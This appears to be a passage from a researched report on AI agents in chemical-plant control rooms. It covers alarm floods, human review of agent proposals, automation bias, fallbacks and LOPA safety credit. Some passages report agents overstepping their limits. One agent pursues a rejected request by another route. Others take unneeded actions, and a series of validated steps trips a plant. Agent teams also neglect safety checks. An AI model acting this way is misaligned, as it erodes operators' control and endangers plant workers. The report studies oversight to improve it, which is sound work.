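In *From Detection to Action*, Vyas, Gill and colleagues (2026) tested two small OpenAI models on a simulated mixing unit and a simulated reactor, and told the models which fault had occurred. Each model call took 2 to 3 seconds, but a complete run averaged 33 to 52 seconds because it included simulation, checking and repeated attempts. On the mixing unit's five faults, GPT-4.1-mini succeeded in all 50 runs and GPT-4o-mini in 41.

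GPT-4o-mini never left out a pump or valve it needed. Its errors came from taking unnecessary actions or choosing the wrong route. When the main pump was degraded, it correctly chose the bypass but also switched on the main pump. When a sensor was faulty, it sometimes chose the bypass even though the normal route still worked. For some faults, asking it to try again fixed every run, but it fixed none when a cooling valve was stuck nearly closed. A validator can keep blocking the same mistake, but a person or another system must still deal with the fault.

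More information didn't reliably help either. *OperAItor* gave GPT-5 nano and the larger GPT-5 mini extra details about the plant in six scenarios that had gone badly. Several times, both models still proposed sending more liquid from a drum back to the column when the drum was already running empty.

### How close did the simulations come to an alarm flood?

The upsets in these studies were probably much quieter than a real alarm flood, though neither study reports how many alarms sounded. *OperAItor*'s plant has only 22 alarms, with deadbands that prevent repeats. If all 22 sounded within ten minutes, they would just reach the range that EEMUA 191 calls hard to cope with. At Toledo, 203 different alarms sounded in the last 75 minutes.

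Alhazmi's agent also had limits that would matter in a flood. New alarms could start it at most once every 15 minutes and 12 times in a 48-hour episode. If it ran as often as possible, it would make its last call 2 hours and 45 minutes after the first. Toledo's flood lasted almost 12 hours, and near the end, about 150 new alarms would have arrived between calls. An engineer could relax these limits, but the results might not hold, since more calls mean more chances for needless action.

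When there are too many alarms to fit in the summary, Alhazmi's software shortens it in a fixed order of priority. The model could then miss the best clue, like an operator who sorts alarms by priority. If there is room, the summary can still report where the flows in and out of the plant don't balance, the kind of information that investigators of the Texas City and Milford Haven accidents wanted operators to have. An agent that reads one summary also doesn't have to acknowledge alarms one by one, which could be an advantage in a flood. Nobody has tested this with a flood of realistic size.

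Alhazmi's 13 scenarios also include no failed sensors or stuck valves, whereas misleading instruments contributed to the accidents at Toledo, Milford Haven and Three Mile Island. *OperAItor* does include a biased pressure sensor, but its protective trips use the true pressure rather than the sensor's reading.

The closest test with large bursts of alarms comes from telecom networks. In *Every Alarm Has a Cause*, Mandarapu and Kunkunuru (2026) generated realistic bursts with known causes. A one-line rule that picks the device with the earliest critical alarm was right 65% of the time, compared with 60% for a language model, or 62.5% when the model could look up how the network was connected. The rule also did best on alarms from a real operator, at 77%. It might do worse in a process plant, since the first alarm after the drum's valve jams comes from downstream of the fault. But these results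 give no reason to assume that a language model will find the cause of a flood better than a simple method.

Neither Alhazmi nor *OperAItor* compared its agent with human operators. Without that comparison, an agent that fails in seven of 20 scenarios could be better than a trained crew or much worse. *OperAItor* can run the same scenarios with people, provided they have the same information and time as the agent. For a fair comparison, the plant would have to keep running while the agent and the operators choose their actions.

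### The case for leaving people out

Alhazmi argues that language models can now handle abnormal situations without a person. He contrasts a chemical plant with a driverless train, which can stop safely when something goes wrong. Stopping a plant loses production, and serious incidents are concentrated in shutdowns and restarts. The plant therefore needs something to keep it running through upsets that engineers did not foresee. Operators have done this job so far.

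Alhazmi answers the usual objection, that language models are too erratic for this work, by arguing that the agent made sound decisions even without a validator and that the short list of permitted actions limits the damage from a wrong one. The SIS also stays in place beneath the agent. The models' low cost and the similar results across three developers suggest that the approach doesn't depend on one product.

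*NuHF Claw* (2026), which proposes an agent for nuclear control rooms, argues instead that giving an agent unrestricted authority to act would break the principle of independent layers of protection and weaken the operator's final say. Alhazmi's agent has much more limited authority, so the concern about layers of protection applies less to it. The concern about the operator's final say still applies, because the agent's actions take effect without an operator's approval. In *Integrating Large Language Model Agents with Digital Twins for Industrial Autonomous Systems*, Xia (2026) found that agents in manufacturing still need people in safety-critical conditions.

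Alhazmi acknowledges that the evidence comes from one simulated process, with no formal safety guarantee and no measure of how performance would change in a real plant. Alhazmi also notes that an operator's familiarity with a plant is most valuable when the plant stops behaving like its model, which is also when the agent's checks are least reliable.

The study gives good evidence that a language model can choose sensibly among prepared responses when it has hours to act. But a fixed table of rules also kept the plant safe in these upsets, so we can't conclude from them that a language model can replace an operator's judgment. Testing that would require upsets with no prepared response, in which some instruments give wrong readings and the plant keeps running while the model decides.

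## How oversight weakens as AI alerts and interventions multiply

Until someone runs such a test, operators will have to supervise AI agents, either by approving their proposals or by watching what they do and stepping in. No published study seems to have measured how well operators do this in a working plant. The Turin and Dublin experiments measured where people looked when they had an AI aid, but only in a simulator. The other evidence comes from laboratory tasks, hospitals, air traffic control and software development, so applying it to a control room is an inference.

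### Too little time to check

Suppose a plant has four agents, one each for the column, the drum, the reactor and the steam system, and the operator has to approve every proposal. If each agent sends six proposals an hour and each proposal takes three minutes to review, the operator needs 72 minutes every hour to review them all. If each agent sends one proposal an hour, the operator needs 12 minutes.

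The four agents tend to be busy at the same time. Suppose each one sends six proposals an hour for 5% of the year and one an hour the rest of the time. If their busy periods were unrelated, all four would be busy at once for about three minutes a year. If every busy period came from an upset that reached all four units, they would be busy at once for 438 hours. The yearly average is five proposals an hour, or 15 minutes of review, in both cases, so it doesn't show how often the busy periods overlap. Real plants fall somewhere in between, but a jammed outlet valve on the drum soon affects the column above it and the equipment below it, so the agents on those units would start sending proposals within minutes of each other.

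The disturbance that triggers the agents also sets off alarms. By the workload formula used earlier, fifteen simple alarms in ten minutes take up about half of an operator's time. That leaves 31 minutes an hour to review 24 proposals, or 78 seconds for a review that needs three minutes. The operator can rush the reviews or let proposals wait, but a proposal that waits ten minutes may no longer suit the plant's current state.

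An agent can also draw attention without proposing anything new. Abbas and colleagues report that in the Turin simulator, a box on the AI aid's panel blinked whenever the aid changed its suggestion. During an upset, a good aid would change its suggestions often.

Medicine offers some evidence on bunching. In *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue*, Ancker, Edwards and colleagues (2017) analysed how 112 primary care clinicians responded to more than 1.2 million automatic reminders, for example about vaccinations. Clinicians became 30% less likely to accept a reminder for each additional one they received per visit, but the number of visits they handled in a year made no difference. This fits the four agents quite well, since acceptance depended on how many messages came at once, and it counts against the idea that people ignore alerts because they are busy.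 However, the study was observational, and a clinician can leave a vaccination for the next visit, while a proposal to cut the drum's feed may expire in minutes.

### When most warnings are false

A plant could save review time by having the validator pass routine proposals and flag only the suspicious ones. How useful the flags are depends on how rare harmful proposals are. If *b* is the share of proposals that are harmful, *h* the share of harmful ones that the validator flags and *f* the share of harmless ones that it flags by mistake, then the share of flags that are true is

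$$\frac{b\,h}{b\,h + (1-b)\,f}$$

Suppose 1% of proposals are harmful, and the validator flags 90% of the harmful ones and 5% of the rest. Of 1,000 proposals, ten are harmful, and the validator flags nine of them along with about 50 of the 990 harmless ones. The operator sees about 59 flags, of which about 15% are correct, and one harmful proposal goes through without a flag.

| Harmful proposals | Harmless proposals flagged | Flags that are true |
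|---|---|---|
| 1% | 5% | 15% |
| 0.5% | 5% | 8% |
| 0.1% | 5% | 2% |
| 1% | 1% | 48% |
| 1% | 0.1% | 90% |

An agent that makes fewer mistakes is safer, but the first three rows show that each flag is then less likely to be correct, which gives the operator less reason to take it seriously. Only a lower rate of mistaken flags fixes this.

Security analysts face a similar share of false alerts when they decide which warnings from network-monitoring software are real attacks. *A Controlled Experiment on the Impact of Intrusion Detection False Alarm Rate* (2023) tested people on simulated queues in which 50% or 86% of the alerts were false. In the worse queue, 14% of alerts were real, which is close to the 15% example. Unlike a plant operator, who has to decide before the plant trips, an analyst can often investigate after the event.

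People who get many false alarms respond more slowly or stop responding, which psychologists call the cry-wolf effect. Bliss, Gilson and Deaton (1995), in *Human Probability Matching Behaviour In Response To Alarms Of Varying Reliability*, gave 138 students alarms that were true 25%, 50% or 75% of the time. Most of the students matched their response rate to the share of alarms that were true.

The most useful experiments for a control room are in *Decision-making and response strategies in interaction with alarms* (Manzey, Gérard and Wiczorek, 2014). In them, 256 students ran a simplified chemical plant while doing other work, and an alarm system checked the quality of the product. The system distinguished good product from bad equally well in every condition. The researchers changed only how often the product was bad, so the share of true alarms ranged from 10% to 90%.

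In the version of the experiment where students couldn't check alarms, those whose alarms were true 10% of the time ended up responding to only about 16% of them. Of the 35 students whose alarms were true half the time or less, 16 ignored more than 90% of them. This was rational, because the students couldn't tell which alarms were true and lost the same number of points for missing a true alarm as for responding to a false one. In a plant, missing a true alarm is usually far worse.

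The effect almost disappeared when a second group of students could check each alarm against reliable data, which took about eight seconds. Even when only 10% of alarms were true, they checked nearly all of them and made the right decision 98% of the time. But checking took time from their other work, and when half or fewer of the alarms were true, they completed about 19% less of it than the first group. Making each check take 14 seconds changed little. But when Manzey and colleagues gave students one more task to do at the same time, 3 of the 12 students with 10% true alarms again ignored more than nine in ten alarms.

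For an operator, this suggests that false flags do limited harm on a quiet day, when there is time to check them, and much more in an upset. The limited harm also depends on each check being quick, and working out whether a proposed feed cut would empty another vessel takes much longer than eight seconds.

The best evidence against a cry-wolf effect comes from a study of real air traffic control. In *Conflict Alerts and False Alerts in En-Route Air Traffic Control*, Wickens, Rice and colleagues (2009) examined radar tracks around 497 alerts that warned controllers of aircraft getting too close. Although 47% of the alerts were false, controllers in centres with more false alerts were no slower to respond to true ones and missed no more of them. Controllers had often acted before the alert sounded.

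False alerts may still do harm that response times don't measure. In *The impacts of systematic false alarms on air traffic controllers' situation awareness*, Diack, Blundell and Li (2024) studied a system in which nearly all the conflict alerts were false. Of 26 controllers they surveyed, 73% reported a higher workload and 38% reported reduced situation awareness.

I would expect operators to be more vulnerable than these controllers.

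Air traffic controllers watch traffic continuously, so they can spot a developing conflict without an alert. An operator with hundreds of loops under automatic control lacks that awareness of each loop and may have lost some of the skill needed to build it.

### Trusting the system too much

Operators can also trust automation too much. Automation bias is the tendency to follow automated advice without checking it properly, and complacency is the failure to check automation that seems to be working. The students in Manzey's experiments showed signs of both, especially when they were busy.

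When 70% of the alarms were true, students checked most of them before acting under the lighter workload, but acted on most without checking when they had the extra task. They also checked fewer all-clear signals with the extra task. In a condition where about 7% of these signals were wrong, the share they checked fell from roughly 40% to about 9%. An operator who relies on a validator is in a similar position, because every proposal the validator doesn't flag is an all-clear signal.

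The students were also more willing to err by acting on an alarm than by ignoring one. They checked alarms that were 90% likely to be false far more often than alarms that were 90% likely to be true, even though the risk of error was the same. This habit is cautious with alarms but could be dangerous with an AI agent, because the agent's message is a request to act and the cautious response may be to refuse.

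Overtrust isn't universal. Some participants in Turin gave up on the aid when it seemed to conflict with the procedures. Following a system that is usually right can also be a reasonable way to save time for something more urgent.

Explanations are only a limited remedy, because they take time to read and an agent that has misdiagnosed a fault will explain its proposal in terms of the wrong fault. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of how software practitioners grant permissions to AI agents, concludes that more transparency does not always make oversight easier. Manzey's students benefited from access to separate data that were always correct, rather than from explanations. A plant can provide separate data, such as readings from a second level sensor or the flows in and out of the drum, but it can't guarantee that they are correct.

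The evidence on accountability is mixed. At one hospital, doctors who wanted to override a warning about a dangerous drug combination had to get a password, which changed daily, from a pharmacist who first explained why the drugs should not be combined. *Physicians' responses to computerized drug interaction alerts with password overrides* reports that doctors still overrode 65.3% of the warnings, within the 49% to 96% range it cites from earlier work. The rule did stop doctors from overriding warnings by reflex. Having operators call a colleague might also prevent reflexive overrides, but the drum with the jammed valve allows only 45 seconds between alarm and trip.

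Compulsory checks seem to have more effect. *Effectiveness of the Prospective Prescription Review System in Reducing Irrational Prescriptions* reports that in another hospital's system, mandatory alerts stopped 97% of the prescriptions they flagged, warnings stopped 54% and reminders about 1%. Part of the difference must come from the prescriptions themselves, because the hospital reserved the stricter levels for more serious problems.

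In both hospital systems, a person makes the decision and software objects to it, whereas operators who review an AI agent's proposals have to come up with the objections themselves.

### Approval by habit

Coding agents are a closer match, because the agent proposes an action and a person approves it. Users of Claude Code, a coding agent from the AI company Anthropic, approve 97% of its permission requests, according to the company's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Resilient Cyber's *the human in the loop illusion* quotes an earlier figure of 93%. Many users no longer review every action, and 62% have switched off the permission checks or told the agent not to ask again about a type of command. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 reports of agents mishandling files. User review played a part in 105 of them, and in 80 of those the user had set the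 agent to run without asking.

A high approval rate doesn't prove that reviewers are careless. If 1% of proposals are harmful, a perfect reviewer approves 99%. Finding out which reviewers are careful requires planting a harmful proposal and seeing who notices it.

In an Anthropic study with 1,053 paid testers, researchers replaced one permission request with a clearly dangerous command partway through a coding session. Only 13.6% of the testers rejected it. The rejection rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. An operator with four busy agents would reach 50 requests in about two hours, and one with four quiet agents would reach 50 by the end of a 12-hour shift.

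An automated check blocked 89% of the same commands. Anthropic published these results to support making that check the default, so it had an interest in the outcome. The testers were also working on code that wasn't theirs and had little to lose. Operators know their plant, and a bad decision could injure them or their colleagues, so they would probably do better than the testers' 13.6%, though how much better is unknown. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure, and a process plant is more like production infrastructure than a test project.

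People without a technical background also approve too much. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 of them supervised a simulated assistant through 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for. Those asked to approve each action allowed about 40% of the overreaching ones. Another group wrote standing rules beforehand, which cut the number of requests from 18 to about 11. This group allowed about 60%, because most of their rules required the assistant to ask for approval, and they usually gave it.

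Refusing can also take more effort than agreeing. One person interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* had rejected several requests, but the agent carried on by another route. In a plant, if the operator rejects an agent's proposed feed cut, the agent might propose a new level setpoint that has much the same effect, and the operator would have to spend another three minutes reviewing it.

Doctors have had such systems for longer. O'Sullivan, Starkey and Pirmohamed (2025), in *Exploring Alert Fatigue, Mitigation Strategies, and Enhancing Drug-Drug Interaction Alert Acceptance*, reviewed 44 studies and estimated that clinicians override 79.8% of warnings about drug combinations. But many of these overrides are correct. Poly, Islam and colleagues (2020), in *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry*, found that reviewers judged 29% to 100% of overrides appropriate,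 depending on the study. At a hospital where doctors overrode 88% of very severe warnings, pharmacists had a recommendation for only 3.2% of the overrides they reviewed, according to *Overall performance of a drug–drug interaction clinical decision support system*. A doctor overriding a warning usually knows the patient and has already thought about the prescription, whereas an operator may be seeing the problem and the proposed action for the first time.

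Other findings suggest that people learn which requests deserve attention. Ancker and colleagues followed six new reminders and found no decline in acceptance as clinicians got used to them. Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans the agent proposes, compared with 3% of its individual permission requests. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) cites Anthropic data showing that experienced users approve more actions automatically but also interrupt the agent more often. This approach works if the user can spot trouble while the agent is running and undo the damage. Programmers can often undo damage by restoring a file, which isn't an option for a plant operator once naphtha has left a drum.

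A plant could check its own records for signs that operators are approving AI proposals out of habit. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) uses the term "override signatures" for the way acceptance rates shift as people tire. If operators approved 90% of proposals at the start of a shift and 99% at the end, with no change in the proposals, they would probably be reading them less carefully.

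### Telling a fault from an intervention

Without AI, operators make most deliberate changes to the plant themselves, so they know about them. If the drum's feed drops by 10% and nobody has touched it, something is probably wrong. Once agents also change setpoints, the same drop could easily be either a fault or an agent's change. Suppose agents cut the feed five times a day, and a fault such as a failing pump does so once a month. Then only about one drop in 150 is caused by a fault. An operator who assumes that an agent caused every drop will nearly always be right, but will miss the failing pump.

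An intervention can also remove the evidence of a fault. Suppose the operator of the drum with the slowly clogging strainer gets an alert when the outlet valve is 80% open, which happens after seven and a half hours. An agent responds by cutting the feed by 10%, so the valve needs to be only 72% open and the alert clears. The valve takes another hour and a quarter to reach 80% again. During that time, the operator sees a steady level, a normal valve position and slightly lower production, while the strainer keeps clogging.

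When a plant has several agents, one agent's intervention can cause alarms and prompt other agents to intervene. If the column's agent lowers a pressure setpoint, the pressure may cross an alarm limit that engineers chose for the old setpoint. The agent's own change would have caused this alarm, but the operator would still have to investigate it like any other. A neighbouring agent may also treat the pressure change as a disturbance and respond, which gives the operator a second intervention to trace.

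No published experiment seems to have tested whether operators with AI agents confuse faults with interventions, so this effect is an inference from how control loops behave. Operators have learned to work with model predictive controllers, which have moved groups of setpoints in refineries for decades, and a DCS normally logs setpoint changes, so the problem may well be manageable. But a predictive controller follows the same targets and limits every time, which lets operators learn what to expect from it. The operators at Yokkaichi, who phoned to ask whether they could stop the AI, were dealing with moves they hadn't thought of. A language-model agent may be harder still to predict, since it can respond differently to the same fault. Operators also have little time to search a log during an alarm flood.

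### When agents leave the checking to each other

*Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) gives a reason to doubt that several agents would catch one another's mistakes and so relieve a plant's operator. The study compared single language-model agents with teams of nine agents, one manager and eight programmers, all running on the same model. One task was to write software that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The agents had to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost below $1,000 per patient. They couldn't do both, so they had to choose how much safety to give up.

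With Anthropic's Mythos Preview, the most capable model tested, the team's software caught 59 percentage points fewer of the sepsis cases than the single agent's software. The gap was about 35 points for two other recent models and 5 points or less for the two least capable models.

Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of this to diffusion of responsibility, in which each member of a group leaves a problem to the others. Teams were less likely than single agents to test the complete software, to discover that it would harm patients, and to fix the harm once they had found it. Across the models, a single agent scored 24 points higher than a team, but the difference shrank to 4 points after the researchers controlled for those three behaviours. A language model labelled the behaviours with access to each run's outcome, which could have biased the labels even though it had to support each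 one with a quotation.

The result held only partly on a second task, a system for recommending news articles while avoiding misinformation. Mythos Preview had the smallest gap on that task, at 3 points, and the three behaviours consistently explained part of the gap for just one of the five models. It's therefore hard to predict how a team will behave from how its model behaves when working alone, or from how the same team did on another task.

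Neither having the agents review each other's work nor giving them a group chat reliably closed the gap. The most reliable remedy was to make one agent responsible for the safety of the whole system, with authority to change any part of it, and to have the manager write down the safety requirements.

These agents wrote software and did not run equipment, so the finding applies to a plant only by analogy. In a plant, the column's agent could keep the column steady by sending more liquid to the drum, and the drum's agent could keep the drum steady by sending it further on, while neither checked whether the last vessel had an open outlet. Roughly the same thing happened at Toledo with people in charge. The agents at the Fadhili gas plant seem to be learned controllers, which don't reason about whose job something is, so the finding probably doesn't apply to them. But an operator could still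 leave the checking to any group of agents, believing that one of them must have done it.

### Could AI reduce the total load?

The strongest reply to all this is that good agents would leave the operator with less to supervise. An agent that fixes a problem early prevents the alarms that would have followed, and software can merge several messages about one fault into a single message. Whether the load falls depends on a simple comparison. If the agents prevent *a* alarms an hour that would each have taken the operator *s* minutes, and send *m* messages that each take *r* minutes to review, the load falls when

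$$a\,s > m\,r$$

Operators averaged 26 seconds per alarm at the highest alarm rate in the Center for Operator Performance experiment. At that speed, four quiet agents, which together need 12 minutes of review an hour, would have to prevent about 28 alarms an hour to save as much time as their review takes. A well-run console gets fewer than six alarms an hour in steady running, so on a quiet day agents that need approval for everything add to the work. Four busy agents, which together need 72 minutes of review an hour, would have to prevent about 166 alarms an hour. That would be about 27% of the alarms at Toledo's rate in the last 75 minutes, which seems possible for an agent that finds the cause early.

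Merging related messages can reduce the time operators need for review. If the four busy agents combined their 24 proposals into six joint ones that took four minutes each, the review time would fall from 72 minutes to 24. But the software has to recognise correctly which proposals belong together. If it merges proposals for two separate faults, the operator may deal with one fault and overlook the other.

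Evidence from hospitals gives some support for reducing the number of alerts. *Using shared clinical decision support to reduce adverse drug events* describes a medical centre that sent clinicians an average of 48 alerts per admission, 92% of them clinically insignificant. After a redesign cut alerts by 75%, clinicians accepted them more readily. There is less evidence for software that learns which alerts to suppress. *Integrating clinical decision support systems, nursing vigilance, and physician prescribing patterns* reports only single-site studies showing that it is feasible.

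Reducing the number of alarms has not always helped control room operators. Stanton recounts a 1989 study by Sanquist and Fujita in which an advanced display removed 80% of the alarms. Operators who used it took more control actions and needed longer to bring the plant under control. Another study from the 1980s found that using logic to suppress alarms brought no improvement. One explanation is that operators used some of the missing alarms to follow what the plant was doing, and had to search for that information elsewhere. An AI agent that resolves upsets without operators seeing it could have a similar effect.

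In Stanton's experiment, forty-five people had to pick out target messages from a scrolling list. They did worse when a message arrived every second than when one arrived every four or eight seconds, but the share of messages that were targets made no difference. This suggests that merging would help most at the peak of a flood, when it slows messages to a rate people can read.

The clearest case of AI reducing operators' work in a real plant is Yokkaichi, where it took over an adjustment they had made every 15 minutes. Most of the review time disappears there because the controller acts without approval and nobody reviews its adjustments. That may be acceptable for two valves with fixed limits and a long record, but it isn't evidence that operators can properly supervise more agents.

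Agents can reduce an operator's total workload and still make the busiest hour worse. Suppose a plant has ten upsets a year that each take an operator an hour of work. Agents resolve nine of them, and the operator spends 12 minutes reviewing each. The agents fail on the tenth, so the operator has to do the full hour of work while reviewing 72 minutes' worth of proposals that don't help.

| | Without agents | With agents |
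|---|---|---|
| Nine upsets that the agents can resolve | 60 minutes each | 12 minutes each |
| One upset that they can't | 60 minutes | 132 minutes |
| Total | 600 minutes | 240 minutes |

The agents cut the operator's work by 60% over the year but more than double it during the upset, when the operator matters most. Peak workload would fall only if the agents sent fewer messages when their actions were failing, and an agent that retries after each failure sends more.

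## Design rules, safety standards and laws for agents in control loops

A plant can limit how many messages its agents send and how much they change. Alarm management already has some rules for this, but hardly anyone has tested them with AI agents. The plant also has to decide what happens when an agent reaches a limit, and determine whether safety analysis and the law still allow the plant to rely on the operator.

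### Alarm rules applied to agents

Alarm standards reserve interruptions for conditions that need a response, and a plant could apply the same rule to its agents. On the drum with the clogging strainer, an agent could interrupt the operator to ask for an inspection within two hours, but not to report that it had trimmed the feed by 1%. There seem to be no published experiments on this rule with plant agents, and results from other settings are mixed. Cutting alerts made clinicians at one medical centre more willing to accept those that remained, but hiding most alarms slowed control room operators down, perhaps because they had used some of them to follow the plant. An agent's routine changes should probably stay visible, for instance as a mark on the feed trend, but make no sound and require no acknowledgement.

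Everything else belongs in a log. Vyas and colleagues call it non-negotiable to record every proposal, the plant information behind it, the validator's decision and the outcome. *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), from the US cybersecurity agency CISA and partners in six other countries, adds that the log should identify the AI separately from human users and other machines. An operator who saw the drum's feed drop by 10% could then check whether an agent had cut it. Nobody has tested whether operators can do this quickly enough during an upset.

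Alarms and agent messages also need a single combined limit. If four suppliers each limit their agent to 10 messages in ten minutes and the DCS keeps to 10 alarms, every system meets the usual benchmark, but the operator can still get 50 messages in that time.

A budget in minutes of work would be more accurate, because a proposal takes longer to review than a simple alarm takes to answer. With 15 alarms in ten minutes at 19 seconds each, the operator has a little over five minutes left, which is enough for one three-minute proposal but not four. Software then has to choose which proposal the operator sees, presumably the most urgent, and the other agents have to manage without approval. It could rank the proposals wrongly, just as engineers can set the wrong alarm priorities. Alarms that count as a safety layer should be exempt from the budget, so they never wait behind a proposal. This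 too is untested with agents.

A plant should measure each operator's worst ten minutes as well as the monthly average, counting alarms, agent messages, interventions and handovers together. Toledo's alarm figures show why the average is not enough. An agent that sends 90 messages a month averages one every eight hours, but all 90 could arrive in a single upset. None of the plants that use AI has published this worst-case figure.

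Finally, an agent needs a limit on the combined effect of its actions, because individually acceptable steps can add up to a harmful change. If each action may cut the drum's feed by up to 5%, six actions can reduce it by up to 26%. *OperAItor*'s forecast check lets a single proposal use up 0.2 of the safety margin, so in principle four in a row could take the margin from 1 to 0.2. A cumulative limit would compare each proposal with the plant's state before the agent's first action.

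This rule has the best evidence of the five, although all of it comes from simulation. In Alhazmi's tests, GLM-5.2 twice tripped the plant through a series of actions that the validator had accepted one at a time. Alhazmi also capped how often alarms could start the agent, but did not compare different caps, so it isn't clear how much a cap helps. A cap that is too tight would block the large production cuts that some upsets need, so an agent needs a fallback if it reaches its cap while the plant is still in trouble.

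### Three fallbacks

The plant can hand control to the operator, hold the unit steady or move it to a prepared safe state, or trip it. The table applies these options to the drum when its 80% alarm sounds, in two cases, the slowly clogging strainer and the outlet valve that jams shut. In the prepared safe state, feed is cut by 25%.

| Fallback | Production lost | Clogged strainer | Jammed valve |
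|---|---|---|---|
| Hand over to the operator | None at first | About 8 minutes to act | 45 seconds to act |
| Hold the last setpoints | None at first | Trip in about 8 minutes | Trip in 45 seconds |
| Move to the prepared state | A quarter | Next alarm in about 2.5 hours | Trip in 1 minute |
| Trip at once | All, until restart | Drum stops filling | Drum stops filling |

Handing over to the operator loses the least production and brings in someone who may understand a fault that the agent doesn't. But the operator may be busy or may misread the situation. In the Turin and Dublin experiments, people without the AI aid took an average of 190 seconds to take over during the alarm flood. One such takeover fits into eight minutes, but four in a row would take almost 13. A handover is safest when the agent makes it early, before using up the available time, and tells the operator what it has tried.

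Holding means freezing the agent's setpoints while the regulatory loops below it keep running. It suits an agent that has lost its connection while the plant is running normally. It does not correct a fault, and it preserves the agent's last action, which may have been the mistake. Returning to the last setpoints an operator chose could be safer, unless the plant has since changed too much for those values to suit it.

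A prepared state is more useful because engineers have worked out beforehand that the plant can stay in it. With the clogged strainer, the feed cut would leave enough time to send someone to the drum, but with the jammed valve it would add only 15 seconds. A crude tower can switch to circulation, which avoids a full restart. However, the fault may have disabled something the prepared state needs, such as a pump, so the control system has to check for that before it starts the move.

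A trip doesn't depend on the operator's attention or the agent's diagnosis, but it stops production, disturbs the neighbouring units and sets off its own burst of alarms. Restarts can be dangerous, as at Texas City, and can bring more alarm floods, as at Toledo in July 2022. An agent that trips the unit whenever its diagnosis is uncertain could therefore make the plant less safe, even if every trip works as designed.

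The fallback should depend on the time left. If the operator can realistically take over before the trip, a handover keeps the most options open. If not, the control system should move the unit to its prepared state, provided this works for the fault, and notify the operator. The SIS remains the last resort. Nobody has compared these fallbacks with real operators and agents in a flood, so this order is inferred from the timings.

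### Stopping without waiting for a decision

At Toledo, managers and engineers kept the crude tower running through a day of repeated high pressure, which is a good reason to decide beforehand when a unit has to stop. The new owner has since set pressure limits for shutting the tower down, but operators still have to carry out the shutdown. Automatic logic could shut it down at the same limits, however many alarms were sounding.

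People who set such a limit during normal operation can weigh lost production against danger without also having to manage an alarm flood. During an upset, each extra half hour may look reasonable, especially to someone who expects the unit to recover. An agent could make it more tempting to continue by always having something else to try.

The objection to automatic stops is that some will be unnecessary, and each one requires a restart. Suppose that a restart carries a 1 in 10,000 chance of a serious accident, and that leaving a unit running through a dangerous upset carries a 1 in 1,000 chance. The stops then reduce the overall risk if more than one in ten of them is necessary. These figures are invented, and a plant would need to estimate its own. It could also set two limits, a lower one that starts circulation and a higher one that trips the unit. Requiring two sensors to agree would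 prevent some false stops, but it could delay a necessary one if a sensor had failed.

The alarm rate could be one of the conditions. More than 100 alarms in ten minutes, which EEMUA 191 calls definitely excessive, suggests the operator can no longer be relied on. But a noisy sensor can produce dozens of alarms by itself, so the logic should also require a real sign of trouble, such as high pressure. There seems to be no published test of this logic.

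### How safety analysis credits the operator

Engineers use layer of protection analysis (LOPA) to estimate how often an upset will lead to an accident. They multiply the upset's frequency by the probability that each protection layer fails when needed. According to Process Improvement Institute's *LOPA Validating Human IPLs and IEs* (2011), every layer must be independent of the cause of the upset and of the other layers. It must also be able to stop the accident in time, and the plant must maintain it and prove that it works as often as the analysis assumes.

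An operator's response to an alarm can count as a protection layer. The layer includes the sensor, the alarm, the operator and the valve or pump the operator uses, so a fault in any of them can defeat it. It is usually assigned a 0.1 probability of failure, but practice varies a lot. *Benchmarking Industry Practices for the Use of Alarms As Safeguards* (2013) reports that some companies give alarms no credit, while others credit them with reducing risk by a factor of up to 100.

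The UK regulator, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), is stricter about higher risk-reduction claims. HSE's *Operator Response within Instrumented Safety Functions* classes an alarm that reduces risk by a factor of up to 10 as a low-integrity safety function. If the plant claims a factor above 10, the alarm and the operator's response count as a safety instrumented system, and the standard IEC 61511 applies. Both kinds are "highly managed alarms", which need more documentation, training and testing than ordinary alarms.

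Take an upset that happens once every 10 years. The operator fails to stop it one time in 10, and the SIS fails one time in 100. The expected accident rate is

$$0.1 \times 0.1 \times 0.01 = 0.0001 \text{ per year}$$

or 1 in 10,000 a year. If an alarm flood makes the operator's failure certain, the middle number becomes 1 and the accident rate becomes 1 in 1,000 a year, ten times higher. A company that had credited the operator with a factor of 100 would have expected 1 in 100,000 a year. It would end up at the same 1 in 1,000, so its estimate would be wrong by a factor of 100.

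Some upsets occur without a flood, so the next table uses assumed operator failure rates of 100% during a flood and 10% otherwise.

| Upsets that come with a flood | Chance that the operator fails | Accident rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.10 | 1 in 10,000 a year |
| 1% | 0.109 | About 1 in 9,200 a year |
| 10% | 0.19 | About 1 in 5,300 a year |
| 50% | 0.55 | About 1 in 1,800 a year |
| All | 1 | 1 in 1,000 a year |

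A serious upset often causes an alarm flood, so a plant doesn't belong in the second row just because it spends 1% of its time in flood. The analysis needs the share of dangerous upsets that come with a flood, which the standard monthly alarm figures don't include.

Assuming that the operator will certainly fail is deliberately harsh. Operators at Toledo traced and stopped the 2019 overflow during a refinery-wide upset. But the usual failure probability of 0.1 already assumes a simple action and clear indications, and a flood removes the clear indications. Logerot (2022), in *Operator Response to Alarm Is an IPL, Now What?*, asks whether plants do enough to ensure that the response succeeds 90% of the time. exida's *Using Alarms as a Layer of Protection* lists nuisance alarms and floods among the factors that affect the operator's dependability.

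If a plant no longer counts the operator as a layer of protection, the safety instrumented system (SIS) may be the only protection left. HSE's *Discipline guidance for assessment of C&I issues in COMAH reports*, which covers major-hazard sites, tells assessors to inspect such cases in detail.

### An agent that causes the upset and filters its alarms

Multiplying the three numbers is valid only if the failures are independent. More generally, if *f* is the frequency of the upset, the accident rate is

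$$f \times P(\text{operator fails} \mid \text{upset}) \times P(\text{SIS fails} \mid \text{upset, operator fails})$$

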